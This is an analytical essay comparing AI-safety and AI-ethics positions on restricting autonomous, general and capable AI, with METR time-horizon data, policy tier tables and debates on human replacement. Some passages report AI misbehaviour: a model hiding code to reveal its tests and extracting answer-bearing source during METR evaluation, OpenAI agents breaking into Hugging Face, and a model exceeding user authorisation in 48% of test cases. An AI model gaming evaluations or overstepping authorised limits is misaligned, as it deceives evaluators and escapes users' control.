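The best model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts it at up to 27 hours. The figures in between come from METR's page and from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

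| Published by METR | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best model at the time | About 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |

METR changed its tasks along the way, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they still show a marked acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* reports METR's original estimate that horizons doubled every seven months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues now estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

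A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can finish, not how many hours it can safely work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and a 50% success rate is far too low for most unsupervised work. The tasks are also self-contained, so METR compares its human times with those of a new hire or a freelancer, who would take longer than someone familiar with the project.

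The exact figures are uncertain, especially for the longest time horizons. METR's January 2026 revision more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, but only to 31 out of 228. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend looks more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while systematic errors in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

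A model that looks for forbidden shortcuts during a test is a poor candidate for unsupervised work, however high it scores. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same way, and the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the cheating.

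Agents also do worse in real workplaces. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, well below 27 hours. The agents fail 75% of the complex coding tasks that involve inference (running trained models). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

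Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR-based estimates of AI time horizons are far longer than the horizons on AI companies' internal work. At a success rate of 80%, Naam's estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. These multiples are uncertain because Naam derived the estimates from a general index of AI capability and did not measure the models on METR's tasks. The other evidence supports a gap in the same direction, and METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

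OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue. This is only weak evidence that capable systems can be kept from acting on their own. If people direct the agents mainly because the agents aren't good enough, they may stop directing them once the agents improve.

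### Footnote 124

In footnote 124 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre concedes that avoiding the triple intersection is harder than one might like, because pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to increase the others. He adds that it may be hard to create an extremely general and capable system "that can't be easily turned autonomous". He is more optimistic in the main text, where he promises "huge utility" from general oracles that only answer questions and from human-level general systems.

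The footnote matters more than its position suggests because his definition of strong autonomy also covers any system that "can easily be made to" act without much oversight. The definition excludes GPT-4, yet programmers had been easily putting GPT-4 into loops with tools since 2023. They had difficulty getting it to finish long tasks reliably. Excluding GPT-4 therefore makes sense only if "easily" applies to success at the task. In that case, a general model's autonomy depends largely on its capability, and a better model would become autonomous with the same hundred lines of code.

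METR's procedure is close to a practical test of the clause. Its staff connect a model to a scaffold, adjust the setup on a small set of practice tasks and measure what the model can finish. The whole process typically takes one to two weeks. If a regulator counted that much work as easy, the leading public models would all have strong autonomy, at least in software. Aguirre's liability rules have a similar clause, under which a "passive" system must be unable to do much by itself even after "modest modification".

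Aguirre's tiers count how many of the three properties are strong, so this means a general, expert-level system would almost always fall in the tier for all three. Self-driving cars can still be in the middle tier because they are narrow, but a general model could stay there only if it were hard to make autonomous. For the most advanced models, the rule against combining all three properties becomes a rule against being general and capable. Gebru and Torres would reject the same models because nobody can specify what those models are for.

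Aguirre, Gebru and Torres all object to advanced general models. Aguirre has no objection in principle to a weaker one such as GPT-4, but Gebru and Torres object to it as much as to its successors. Aguirre would also change his mind about advanced models if there were a reliable way to keep them from acting on their own.

### What could still keep them apart

A developer can restrict access to a model by running it only on its own computers, refusing to connect it to tools, and looking for customers whose requests suggest they are running it in a loop. This makes it harder to turn the model into an agent, though a customer can still pass the model's text to another program. The restrictions stop working once a developer publishes the model itself, since Aguirre expects users to be able to remove built-in safeguards. They also don't restrain the developer. The agents that broke into Hugging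 Face belonged to OpenAI and were running in its own exercise. Commercial pressure also tends to shorten restrictions. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations but planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users within days.

Training could also produce a model that is bad at acting even when somebody connects it to tools. Footnote 124 suggests training either "myopic" systems that plan poorly or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both approaches would make a model less useful. Planning helps a model prove theorems and debug software, and many useful questions are about what to do. These include almost all the questions answered by Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a safe tool.

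Bengio's Scientist AI, which would estimate probabilities without having goals, partly avoids this drawback because it could still assess a plan that a person proposed. Its training would also never reward steering users towards easy questions or changing the world to make it more predictable, which addresses one of Branwen's worries about oracles. But the predictor would become part of an agent if a scaffold kept carrying out whichever action it rated most likely to earn money, just as the chess classifier becomes a player once a program makes its moves.

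The remaining option is to leave the model alone and regulate what people connect it to. This has some promise because a scaffold is ordinary code and far shorter than the model it controls. Aguirre hopes that engineers will be able to prove mathematically that such programs have certain properties, for example that a person can always shut the system down. For the pharmacy's assistant, they might prove that no order goes out without a pharmacist's approval, whatever text the model produces. The proof wouldn't show that the pharmacist had read the order, and it wouldn't cover a different scaffold that somebody else wrote.

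Training can also make a model more likely to respect limits when it does act. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what its users authorised. Without the safeguards used in products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement, though OpenAI was testing its own models. The improvement is also likely to increase autonomy, because customers will leave an agent that respects limits alone for longer.

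Rules about deployment can work like speed limits, even if models are easy to convert into autonomous agents. Most people obey, the authorities catch some of those who don't, and society survives the rest. That may be enough for the dangers Mitchell and colleagues describe, such as an agent that empties a bank account, but not for Aguirre's worst case, in which one sufficiently capable agent could do irreversible damage. A government that takes that case seriously has to stop nearly every conversion, and the surest way to do that is to restrict the models.

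## Which systems would each position rule out?

Aguirre, Mitchell and the AI-ethics critics would give a government quite different lists of systems to restrict. This section compares the lists using eight systems, four narrow and four general. The narrow ones are AlphaFold, the face recognition that police use to identify suspects, a self-driving car, and an autonomous weapon that hunts one kind of target. The general ones are a chatbot as capable as GPT-4, a superhuman oracle that only answers questions, a leading agent model from December 2026, and a hypothetical superintelligence.

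### Scoring the eight systems

Aguirre's appendix gives a few examples of systems on either side of each of his thresholds, which settle seven of the 24 scores below. His definitions settle three more, because he places superintelligence beyond full AGI, which already combines all three properties. Scores marked "A" are his. The rest are inferences from his definitions, and he might dispute some.

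| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak (A) | Strong (A) |
| Police face recognition | Weak | Weak | Depends on the product |
| Self-driving car | Strong (A) | Weak (A) | Strong, if it matches expert drivers |
| Narrow autonomous weapon | Strong | Weak | Strong, if it identifies targets as well as a trained soldier |
| GPT-4-class chatbot | Weak (A) | Strong (A) | Weak (A) |
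| Superhuman oracle | Weak, unless it is easy to convert | Strong | Strong |
| Leading agent model, December 2026 | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Superintelligence | Strong (A) | Strong (A) | Strong (A) |

The agent model's scores are fairly safe inferences. Aguirre already counted o3 as strong in intelligence and thought o3 with tools and a scaffold might perform at expert level in mathematics, programming and some of the hard sciences. The leading agents are now far better than o3.

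Face recognition is harder to grade. It is closely related to image classifiers, which Aguirre lists as lacking strong autonomy. He also writes that narrow AI now recognises images better than any human. But Gebru, who co-authored a 2018 study that found racial and gender bias in face recognition (Fortune, 2022), has said that the software was much less accurate than humans for many people. The score therefore depends on the product, and perhaps on the person being identified.

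### Applying the three rules

The next table applies the critics' demand for a defined task, Aguirre's tiers, and Mitchell and colleagues' bar on full autonomy. The results follow from each rule as its supporters have worded it, and don't always match those supporters' views of a system.

| System | Does it have a defined task? | Aguirre's tiers | Mitchell and colleagues' bar on full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
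| AlphaFold | Yes | RT-1: allowed, perhaps with a safety case | Allowed |
| Police face recognition | Yes | RT-0 or RT-1: allowed, with a safety case at most | Allowed |
| Self-driving car | Yes, on stated roads and in stated weather | RT-2: allowed with registration, a safety case and audits | Allowed |
| Narrow autonomous weapon | Yes | RT-2: as for the car | Allowed if the test is writing code, rejected if it is human control |
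| GPT-4-class chatbot | No | RT-1: allowed, perhaps with a safety case | Allowed |
| Superhuman oracle | No | RT-2, or RT-3 if it is easy to make it act | Allowed |
| Leading agent model | No | RT-3: allowed only with official approval and guarantees | Rejected if it can run new code beyond set limits |
| Superintelligence | No | RT-4 above the caps on computation, otherwise RT-3 | Rejected on the same condition |

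The self-driving car passes all three rules, although Mitchell and colleagues' wording could confuse a reader. They call some experimental vehicles "fully autonomous", meaning that the vehicles drive without human input. The full autonomy they want to stop involves a system writing its own software, which the car doesn't do. They also list quicker journeys as a possible benefit of a self-driving agent.

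### The chatbot

GPT-4 is strong only in generality, so Aguirre's scheme would restrict it only lightly. Its developer would have to report how much computation it used, but Aguirre wants such reports for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP, including narrow ones. Aguirre compares using the general systems of early 2025 to having "a smart but limited temp worker", and thinks society has absorbed them relatively smoothly.

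Gebru's central case is the chatbot. In the AI Now Institute interview, she rejects even the idea of building ChatGPT with fewer resources. Aguirre puts a small language model among the least problematic kinds of AI because it is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. Making a chatbot smaller would therefore make it less problematic to Aguirre, but it wouldn't answer Gebru's objection because the chatbot's task would be no better defined.

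GPT-4's position also looks odd next to that of MuZero, another of Aguirre's own examples. He scores MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games without being told the rules, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in at least RT-2, where its developer would need to register it and pay for independent audits. GPT-4 has only one strong property, so it could give bad medical advice to millions of people and stay in RT-1.

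Aguirre could correct this by making exceptions. In a footnote he suggests that some especially risky uses should get more scrutiny than the count implies, and says an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. A regulator could do the same for chatbots that give medical advice. But each exception replaces the three properties with a judgement about use, which is how the first draft of the EU's AI Act worked.

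### Face recognition

None of the three rules would stop the police from using face recognition. The input is a photograph, the output is a list of likely matches, and engineers can measure how often the list is wrong. The software doesn't act by itself or write code.

When Ovide (2020), in *A case for banning facial recognition*, asked whether law enforcement could use facial recognition responsibly, Gebru replied that it "should be banned at the moment" and that she didn't know about the future. Part of her reason was that her research with Joy Buolamwini had found large differences in error rates, especially between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women. She also worried about automation bias, in which someone who doubts that a photograph shows the suspect accepts the match because the computer rates it 99% certain.

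Better testing might deal with those problems, but Gebru added that "even perfect facial recognition can be misused". She cited the Baltimore police, who used it during the Freddie Gray protests to identify protesters from their social media profiles. The system worked as specified. Six years later, in the AI Now interview, she still listed face recognition among the "bad things" in computer vision, alongside recognising people by their walk, and contrasted it with recognising plants and looking for tumours in medical images. All of these are narrow tasks, so although Gebru requires a system to have a defined task, she doesn't approve of every system that has one.

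Aguirre's tiers don't mention face recognition, but a product that is worse than a trained human examiner would fall into RT-0 and face no requirements, because it is weak in all three properties. If the vendor fixes the errors that Gebru and Buolamwini found, the product becomes strong in capability and moves up to RT-1. This makes sense for Aguirre's main worry, since an incompetent system is unlikely to escape anyone's control. It is backwards for people whom the police might arrest because of a false match, since the less accurate product puts them at greater risk but faces no requirements.

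Mitchell and colleagues' argument is about agents and doesn't address face recognition. Their point about misplaced trust is similar to Gebru's about automation bias, but they use it to explain why autonomy makes errors worse. Police software that only suggests a match has very little autonomy.

### The weapon

The campaign Stop Killer Robots is concerned with weapons able to "select targets and to use force without a specific human command", in the words of a former Google employee interviewed in Internet Health Report (2022). The interview mentions a small Turkish drone with built-in face recognition and, reportedly, some autonomous features. The former employee thought it was already technically possible to build drones that track people down by their faces, though face recognition wasn't accurate enough for that.

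A drone that finds the person in a photograph and attacks them can pass a test of scope. Its makers could specify the range, the lighting and the acceptable rate of mistaken identity, then test it with dummies and publish the results. Those specifications and results are irrelevant to whether a machine should decide to kill somebody.

The drone fails any test of human control, but it doesn't clearly break Mitchell and colleagues' proposed rule. If its software is fixed, it can't create and run new code, so it is at most a multi-step agent on their scale. Yet they call autonomous weapons perhaps the most controversial kind of autonomous system, and say that these weapons raise questions of accountability and moral responsibility beyond those raised by purely digital agents. They also want people to be able to say "no" when a system departs from human goals, which nobody can do to a drone that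 no longer accepts orders. These reasons apply to the drone, so the rule needs rewording to cover it clearly. Adewumi and colleagues' version already covers the drone, because it depends on whether a responsible person oversees the system.

Aguirre's scheme puts both the drone and the self-driving car in RT-2. The drone's maker would need a safety case showing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. This requirement suits a weapon poorly because a weapon is meant to do harm, so the authority would have to decide that only harm to the wrong people counts. Like a car company, the maker could also try to avoid strict liability by arguing that its system is narrow. Aguirre appears to want military AI regulated, since he lists its exemption among the flaws of the EU's AI Act, but his tiers contain no separate rule for weapons.

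The "yes" in the table does not mean that Gebru would approve of building the drone. She has objected to military uses of AI. In a 2022 interview with O'Brien of the Associated Press, she said that the government was using in warfare the technologies critics had warned about, and then using them to keep out the refugees the warfare created. In 2026 she told Scientific American that scientific research needed incentives that didn't come from corporations or the military. She did not set out a rule for autonomous weapons in either remark.

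The row also depends on the weapon being narrow. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a public conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes general models, over where to draw the line on autonomous weapons. If one of those models chose the targets, the system would probably be in RT-3, and testers would again have difficulty establishing what else the model might do.

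### The oracle and the agent

Mitchell and colleagues would allow the oracle, Aguirre would allow it under supervision if it is hard to turn into an agent, and the critics would reject it. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks instead of "a presumably all-knowing system such as AGI", and a machine that answers any question better than an expert fits that description about as closely as any machine could. Estimating probabilities might count as a defined task, but Gebru and Torres want tasks narrow enough for people to write safety protocols for them, and a hospital and a weapons inspector would need different protocols for the oracle's answers.

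The agent model fails the critics' test, and it also fails Mitchell's if nothing confines the code it runs. Aguirre's rules put it in RT-3 or RT-4, depending on how much computation it uses. A model can reach his caps even if its own training run stays below them, because its total includes the computation behind any training data that another AI produced. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model partly on answers from an older model, which took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Neither run exceeds the cap of 10²⁷, but the new model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁷, so Aguirre's rules would prohibit it. Trial versions that people looked at and threw away don't count toward the total.

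The cap on speed applies to a whole system of connected models. On Aguirre's figures, a team of 10,000 to 100,000 copies would reach it if each worked through text at human speed. So a single agent could be in RT-3 while a large enough team of its copies was in RT-4. This seems right, because that many agents working together can do things that one can't, but it means an inspector would have to examine how a customer runs the model as well as the model itself.

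Developers would have to make different changes to satisfy each group. Removing the agent's ability to run code would be enough for Mitchell and colleagues. It would satisfy Aguirre only if customers couldn't easily restore the ability. Gebru would still object to the resulting chatbot.

### Opposing a goal and opposing a system

AlphaFold passes all three rules, but Aguirre says that DeepMind, the company that made it, was founded specifically to develop AGI. Someone can welcome AlphaFold and still object to DeepMind's founding goal, and no score for AlphaFold would reflect that objection.

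Much of the critics' case concerns questions that testing a model could not answer. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask who gets to shape the goals of AI research and what makes a goal legitimate. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres complain that researchers are working to create "safe AGI" without seriously asking whether anyone should build it. On its page about the paper, DAIR asks how AGI became a dominant goal. Part of the AI Now Institute's answer is that companies such as OpenAI took up the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing.

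If AGI were impossible, the safety proposals would lose their main target, and a company that tried to build a superintelligence and failed would have done little of the harm they exist to prevent. The critics would lose much less, because they also object to harms that have already happened in the pursuit of AGI. At a 2023 event with Torres, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru accused AI companies of taking artists' work without consent and exploiting the workers who clean up their products. She mentioned a Kenyan worker who had filtered ChatGPT's outputs and said that five months of it had left him in such a state that he lost his family.

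Merely announcing a model can do damage. In the AI Now Institute interview, Gebru discussed Meta's No Language Left Behind, a single model for translating 200 languages, 55 of them African. She said that when Meta presented it, potential investors told small African language companies to close because they assumed Meta had solved the problem. Translation is a reasonably well-defined task, and the model wasn't acting on its own. The harm came from investors' belief that one large model would soon do everything, and a licensing authority can't control what investors believe.

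Suppose a company that has never mentioned AGI, and only wants better customer service, ends up with a system that is strong in autonomy, generality and capability. Aguirre's rules would apply in full, because the danger doesn't depend on what the company intended. Gebru would also object, but because the system has no defined task. The complaints about AGI as a goal wouldn't apply to this company.

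This helps to explain why Gebru didn't welcome the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, although a pause would have held up the kind of model she criticises. She told Truthdig's audience that the response she and others published dealt with exploited workers, synthetic text polluting the information people rely on, and the use of AI against refugees. She wanted companies to prove that they had permission for their training data. She also said that Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company "the next day", though the announcement actually came a few months later. A pause delays a system but leaves the same companies in charge, with the same aim and the same data.

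The division is not absolute. Aguirre writes at length about the companies' motives, concludes that "what drives the race is power", and wants public alternatives to corporate AI. Gebru has criticised particular systems for years, especially face recognition. But Aguirre's restrictions depend on what a system can do, and would apply equally to a charity and a corporation. Gebru often objects partly because of who builds a system and for whom. She admires Te Hiku Media's speech tools for the Māori language, and approves of the organisation's refusal to license its data to an American company because its work had to serve Māori people first. If that company had built a Māori speech recogniser from the same recordings, with the same error rate, Gebru would judge it differently from Te Hiku's, even though both would fall into the same tier under Aguirre's scheme.

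## Do the two camps object to replacing people for the same reasons, and for how long?

Both camps accuse AI companies of trying to replace people, but they don't always mean the same thing by "replace". A company may replace its workers with machines. A court or a hospital may let machines make decisions that used to take human judgement. And some people hope that machines, or our descendants altered by technology, will one day replace the human species. A person can oppose one of these and accept the others, or oppose all three, each for a different reason.

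### Workers and experts

Aguirre explains every kind of replacement the same way, whether the person is a bookkeeper, a judge or the head of a company. A system that lacks autonomy, generality or capability still needs a person to supply what is missing, so it changes people's work without making them unnecessary. A system with all three, in the triple intersection, needs nobody, which is why he says it would allow people to be "wholesale replaced".

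The AI Now Institute is more concerned with who decides. It complains that stories about AGI transforming work treat workers as "collateral damage", when workers ought to take part in the change as experts on their own jobs. Nurses, for example, have pushed for a say in how hospitals use AI in patient care. AI Now thinks AGI makes such arguments harder to win. People who sold earlier technical fixes had to show how the technology would solve the problem. Nobody has to explain how AGI will do a nurse's job, because it is supposed to be able to do anything.

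Human judgement can be set aside before any machine is good enough to replace it. AI Now describes how people with technical skills come to be treated as experts in fields they don't know well. Its example is a *Nature* paper that reported more than 40 new materials from an automated laboratory. Two materials chemists soon criticised the paper for missing systematic errors. AI Now also worries that officials who expect AGI to make the great discoveries may decide that governments needn't pay for science.

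Suppose a hospital's executives buy software that overrules nurses on which patients should see a doctor first. The software is accurate, does nothing else, and stops when the executives switch it off. Aguirre's main worry, loss of control, hardly arises. AI Now would still object if nobody had consulted the nurses. Now suppose the nurses themselves choose a general agent and hand it more and more decisions until no one can check them. AI Now's objection about consultation is weaker here, but Aguirre's worry is much stronger.

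AI Now and Aguirre both fear the concentration of power when a few companies own the machines. But AI Now mostly fears what powerful people will do to everyone else with AI, while Aguirre also expects the powerful to lose control of it.

### Two kinds of extinction

Torres has written most about replacing the species. In the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres calls the plan to replace humans with supposedly superior posthumans "digital eugenics". Older eugenicists wanted to improve the human species, whereas this version would eliminate it. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) credits the term to a member of the safety camp, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute.

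Torres separates two senses of extinction. "Terminal extinction" happens when our species dies out. "Final extinction" happens when it dies out without leaving any posthuman successors. The difference is easiest to see in examples:

| What happens | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone and nothing succeeds us | Yes | Yes |
| People create posthumans, then die out | Yes | No |
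| Posthumans live alongside ordinary humans | No | No |
| A superintelligence kills everyone and survives | Yes | Depends on whether it counts as a successor |

The last row is awkward because some philosophers define "humanity" broadly. Nick Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a superintelligence that had killed all of us. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Under definitions like these, two people can agree that humanity must not go extinct even if one of them is working to replace *Homo sapiens*.

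People also disagree about why extinction would be bad. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On an "equivalence view", only the process matters, so extinction is only as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. On a "further-loss view", the absence of future people is an additional and possibly far larger loss. Some longtermists estimate that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. If every life counts equally, losing them would be roughly 10⁴⁸ times as bad as the deaths of the eight billion people alive today.

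Someone who accepts that calculation has a strong reason to prevent a superintelligence from killing everyone, but also a strong reason not to give up the technology forever if the digital future depends on it. Torres, who mostly holds an equivalence view, sees no such loss in giving it up.

### Torres against Yudkowsky and Soares

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that companies must stop trying to build superintelligence. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Torres agrees that the companies should stop, but calls the book propaganda for a future without humans.

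According to Torres, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves out the words "in the near future". Torres quotes a footnote to a 2024 report in which MIRI wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic and would squander a great deal of potential", and that it wanted humanity to build them "only once we know how to do so safely". Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers that humanity "could still decide not to build" superintelligence, which sounds like a case for never building it.

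Torres also argues, mostly from Yudkowsky's conversations, that the two authors care only about final extinction. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he didn't mind a better organism replacing us, but worried that "the organism won't be better". Elsewhere he said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about one another and had fun, he would "ultimately make that trade-off". From this Torres concludes that an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill us and a controllable one would help posthumans replace us.

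Yudkowsky and Soares describe their position differently. They think the problem of making a superintelligence safe is "possible to solve in principle", and they object to building one before anybody knows how. They write that humanity shouldn't be "replaced by something bleak". Yudkowsky insists that nobody faces the choice to make the sacrifice in his hypothetical.

The MIRI footnote clearly supports Torres's claim about the length of the ban, but not the further claim that the authors want superintelligence "as quickly as possible", since MIRI wrote "someday" and made safety a condition. Torres also writes that Yudkowsky would "happily" make the trade, but Yudkowsky didn't say that. The remarks about replacement are all Yudkowsky's, so they are poor evidence of what Soares thinks.

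Yudkowsky's remarks are still hard to explain away. In one conversation he questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have transhuman ones, and he wondered whether people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park. But he also saw a case for letting people already alive choose eternal youth without brain upgrades, which seems inconsistent with planning to get rid of them.

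Consent matters more to this dispute than Torres's article suggests. In the 2025 paper, Torres writes that nothing would be bad about extinction if everyone freely chose not to have children. By the same standard, a world in which every person willingly became posthuman, or died childless after a long life, wouldn't be bad merely because *Homo sapiens* had ended. Torres's stronger objection is that people would not really be choosing, because a small group would build the technology and sideline everyone else. In the Truthdig article, Torres also asks readers to value the species "as an end in itself", which is hard to reconcile with a pure equivalence view, but Torres admits some sympathy for other views, including a further-loss view called "humanism".

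Brennan argues in *Asterisk* magazine that Torres confuses the premises of a debate with the participants' beliefs. To a medieval peasant, Republicans and Democrats would seem to agree about nearly everything, since both believe in elections and free speech. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen share the premise that intelligent descendants of humanity should spread to the stars, but Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that delaying it costs lives. Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres can quote Yudkowsky's opinions directly and hardly needs the TESCREAL label to describe them. Applied to somebody like Aguirre, who wants to keep the future human, the label would suggest an ambition he doesn't have.

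### Until when?

Torres wants a permanent ban on efforts to build superintelligence for two reasons. The first is that nobody could stay in control of a system that keeps rewriting itself. Torres quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a guarantee that every new version will be as safe as the last to a perpetual motion machine. The second reason is that even a controllable superintelligence would lead to our replacement.

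Yampolskiy's comparison of controllable superintelligence to perpetual motion assumes what it needs to prove. Physicists rule out perpetual motion because it would break well-tested laws, and no comparable law says that people can't control a superintelligence. Torres makes a stronger point, that Yudkowsky and Soares give no convincing reason to think control is possible. But if control is impossible, a ban that lasts until scientists agree on a safe method would never end. The case for making a ban permanent from the start therefore depends on the second reason, that people shouldn't build even a safe superintelligence.

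The proposals differ a good deal in how long they would last:

| Who proposes it | How long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Until 2040 | The date |
| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years | The end of the period |
| MIRI, in its 2024 report | No fixed period | Knowing how to build such systems safely |
| Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence | No fixed period | Scientific consensus and strong public support |
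| Aguirre | No fixed period | A guarantee of security, and a collective decision to go ahead |
| Sanders and Casar | Permanent | Only another law |
| Torres | Permanent | Nothing |

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published a widely read forecast of AI catastrophe in 2025, thinks people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It wants a delay so that the world has time to prepare. Torres dismisses the group's forecast as mostly science fiction, because each added detail makes a story more believable but less likely to be true.

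Even people who signed the same one-sentence Statement disagree about whether it proposes a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (The Decoder, *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*). Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, not a temporary pause. The wording allows both readings because it includes conditions for lifting the prohibition, which could last five years or forever.

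Aguirre's position is between those of Torres and MIRI. He agrees with MIRI that a ban could end, but he would require people to decide together that they wanted superintelligence, in addition to a technical solution. That partly answers Torres's second reason, since nobody could impose a posthuman future just by showing that it was safe. But it doesn't protect a minority. If 70% of the world's eight billion people approved, the other 2.4 billion would still have to live with a decision they hadn't approved. A permanent ban would protect those people, but it would also bind later generations who might want something else.

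Any of these bans would need enforcement. Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries developing AI, even at the risk of nuclear war. Brennan replies that Torres's moratorium would also need some threat of force. A permanent ban would be harder to enforce, because governments would have to maintain it as chips and algorithms improved.

### Opposing what may never be built

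Torres supports a permanent ban while doubting that anyone is close to building a superintelligence. AI Now is also sceptical about AGI, citing a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. METR has found that AI agents can now finish far longer tasks than they could then. The researchers may still be right about scaling alone, since developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, but their answers are no longer good evidence that AGI is far off.

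Torres's view of the danger has changed. In 2023, Torres wrote in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* that nobody had given a plausible account of how AGI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky had imagined tiny artificial bacteria that spread through the air, hide in people's blood and kill them all at the same moment. Torres also considered the reply that a superintelligence could do things that look like magic to us, and answered that once magic is allowed, it might just as well not destroy us. By 2025, Torres agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, perhaps as carelessly as people destroy ant colonies to build a road. That comparison suggests why it might happen but doesn't explain how, which is what Torres had asked for in 2023.

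People can consistently oppose something that may be a long way off. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" could be true of a machine that nobody builds for 500 years, and several countries banned human reproductive cloning before anybody could do it. But supporters of such a ban still need to explain why it should be a priority now.

Torres can't easily give the common answer that even a small chance of losing everything deserves attention, having rejected that kind of reasoning in 2023. If a tiny probability of an enormous loss were enough, Torres wrote, a warning that your next sneeze will blow up the universe would be a good reason never to sneeze again. Torres could better answer that the attempt is already expensive. The 2025 article cites an estimate that about $1.5 trillion would go into the race that year, and lists other uses for the money, such as health care and ending poverty.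 Gebru's complaints about exploited workers and stolen art don't depend on any forecast either.

So Gebru and Torres can consistently oppose the race to build AGI while doubting that anyone will build it soon. Their position gives weaker support to a ban on superintelligence alone, because if superintelligence is decades away, such a ban would leave today's chatbots, data centres and working conditions as they are. Someone mainly concerned about present harm would get more from rules about training data and pay.

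AI Now also thinks that warnings about extinction can backfire by making flawed systems look all-powerful, which attracts customers, and by encouraging the United States to race China for a supposedly decisive technology. This objection applies better to warnings than to bans, because investors may be impressed by a claim that a company's product could end the world, but presumably less by a law that stops the company from finishing it.

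### Who has signed whose campaigns

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* had 71,390 signatures by July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, lists the ten names at the top of the Statement's front page, which include Hinton, Bengio, the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. None of the ten is a prominent AI-ethics critic. It is unclear whether Gebru or Torres signed, refused or never considered it. At least one person whom Torres accuses of wanting superintelligence eventually, Soares, backed the Statement, although he would have worded it differently.

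The institute also helped organise *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which comes closer to a joint campaign. The declaration has 34 principles, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Its preamble condemns a "race to replace" people in their jobs, relationships and decision-making roles, and an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity itself.

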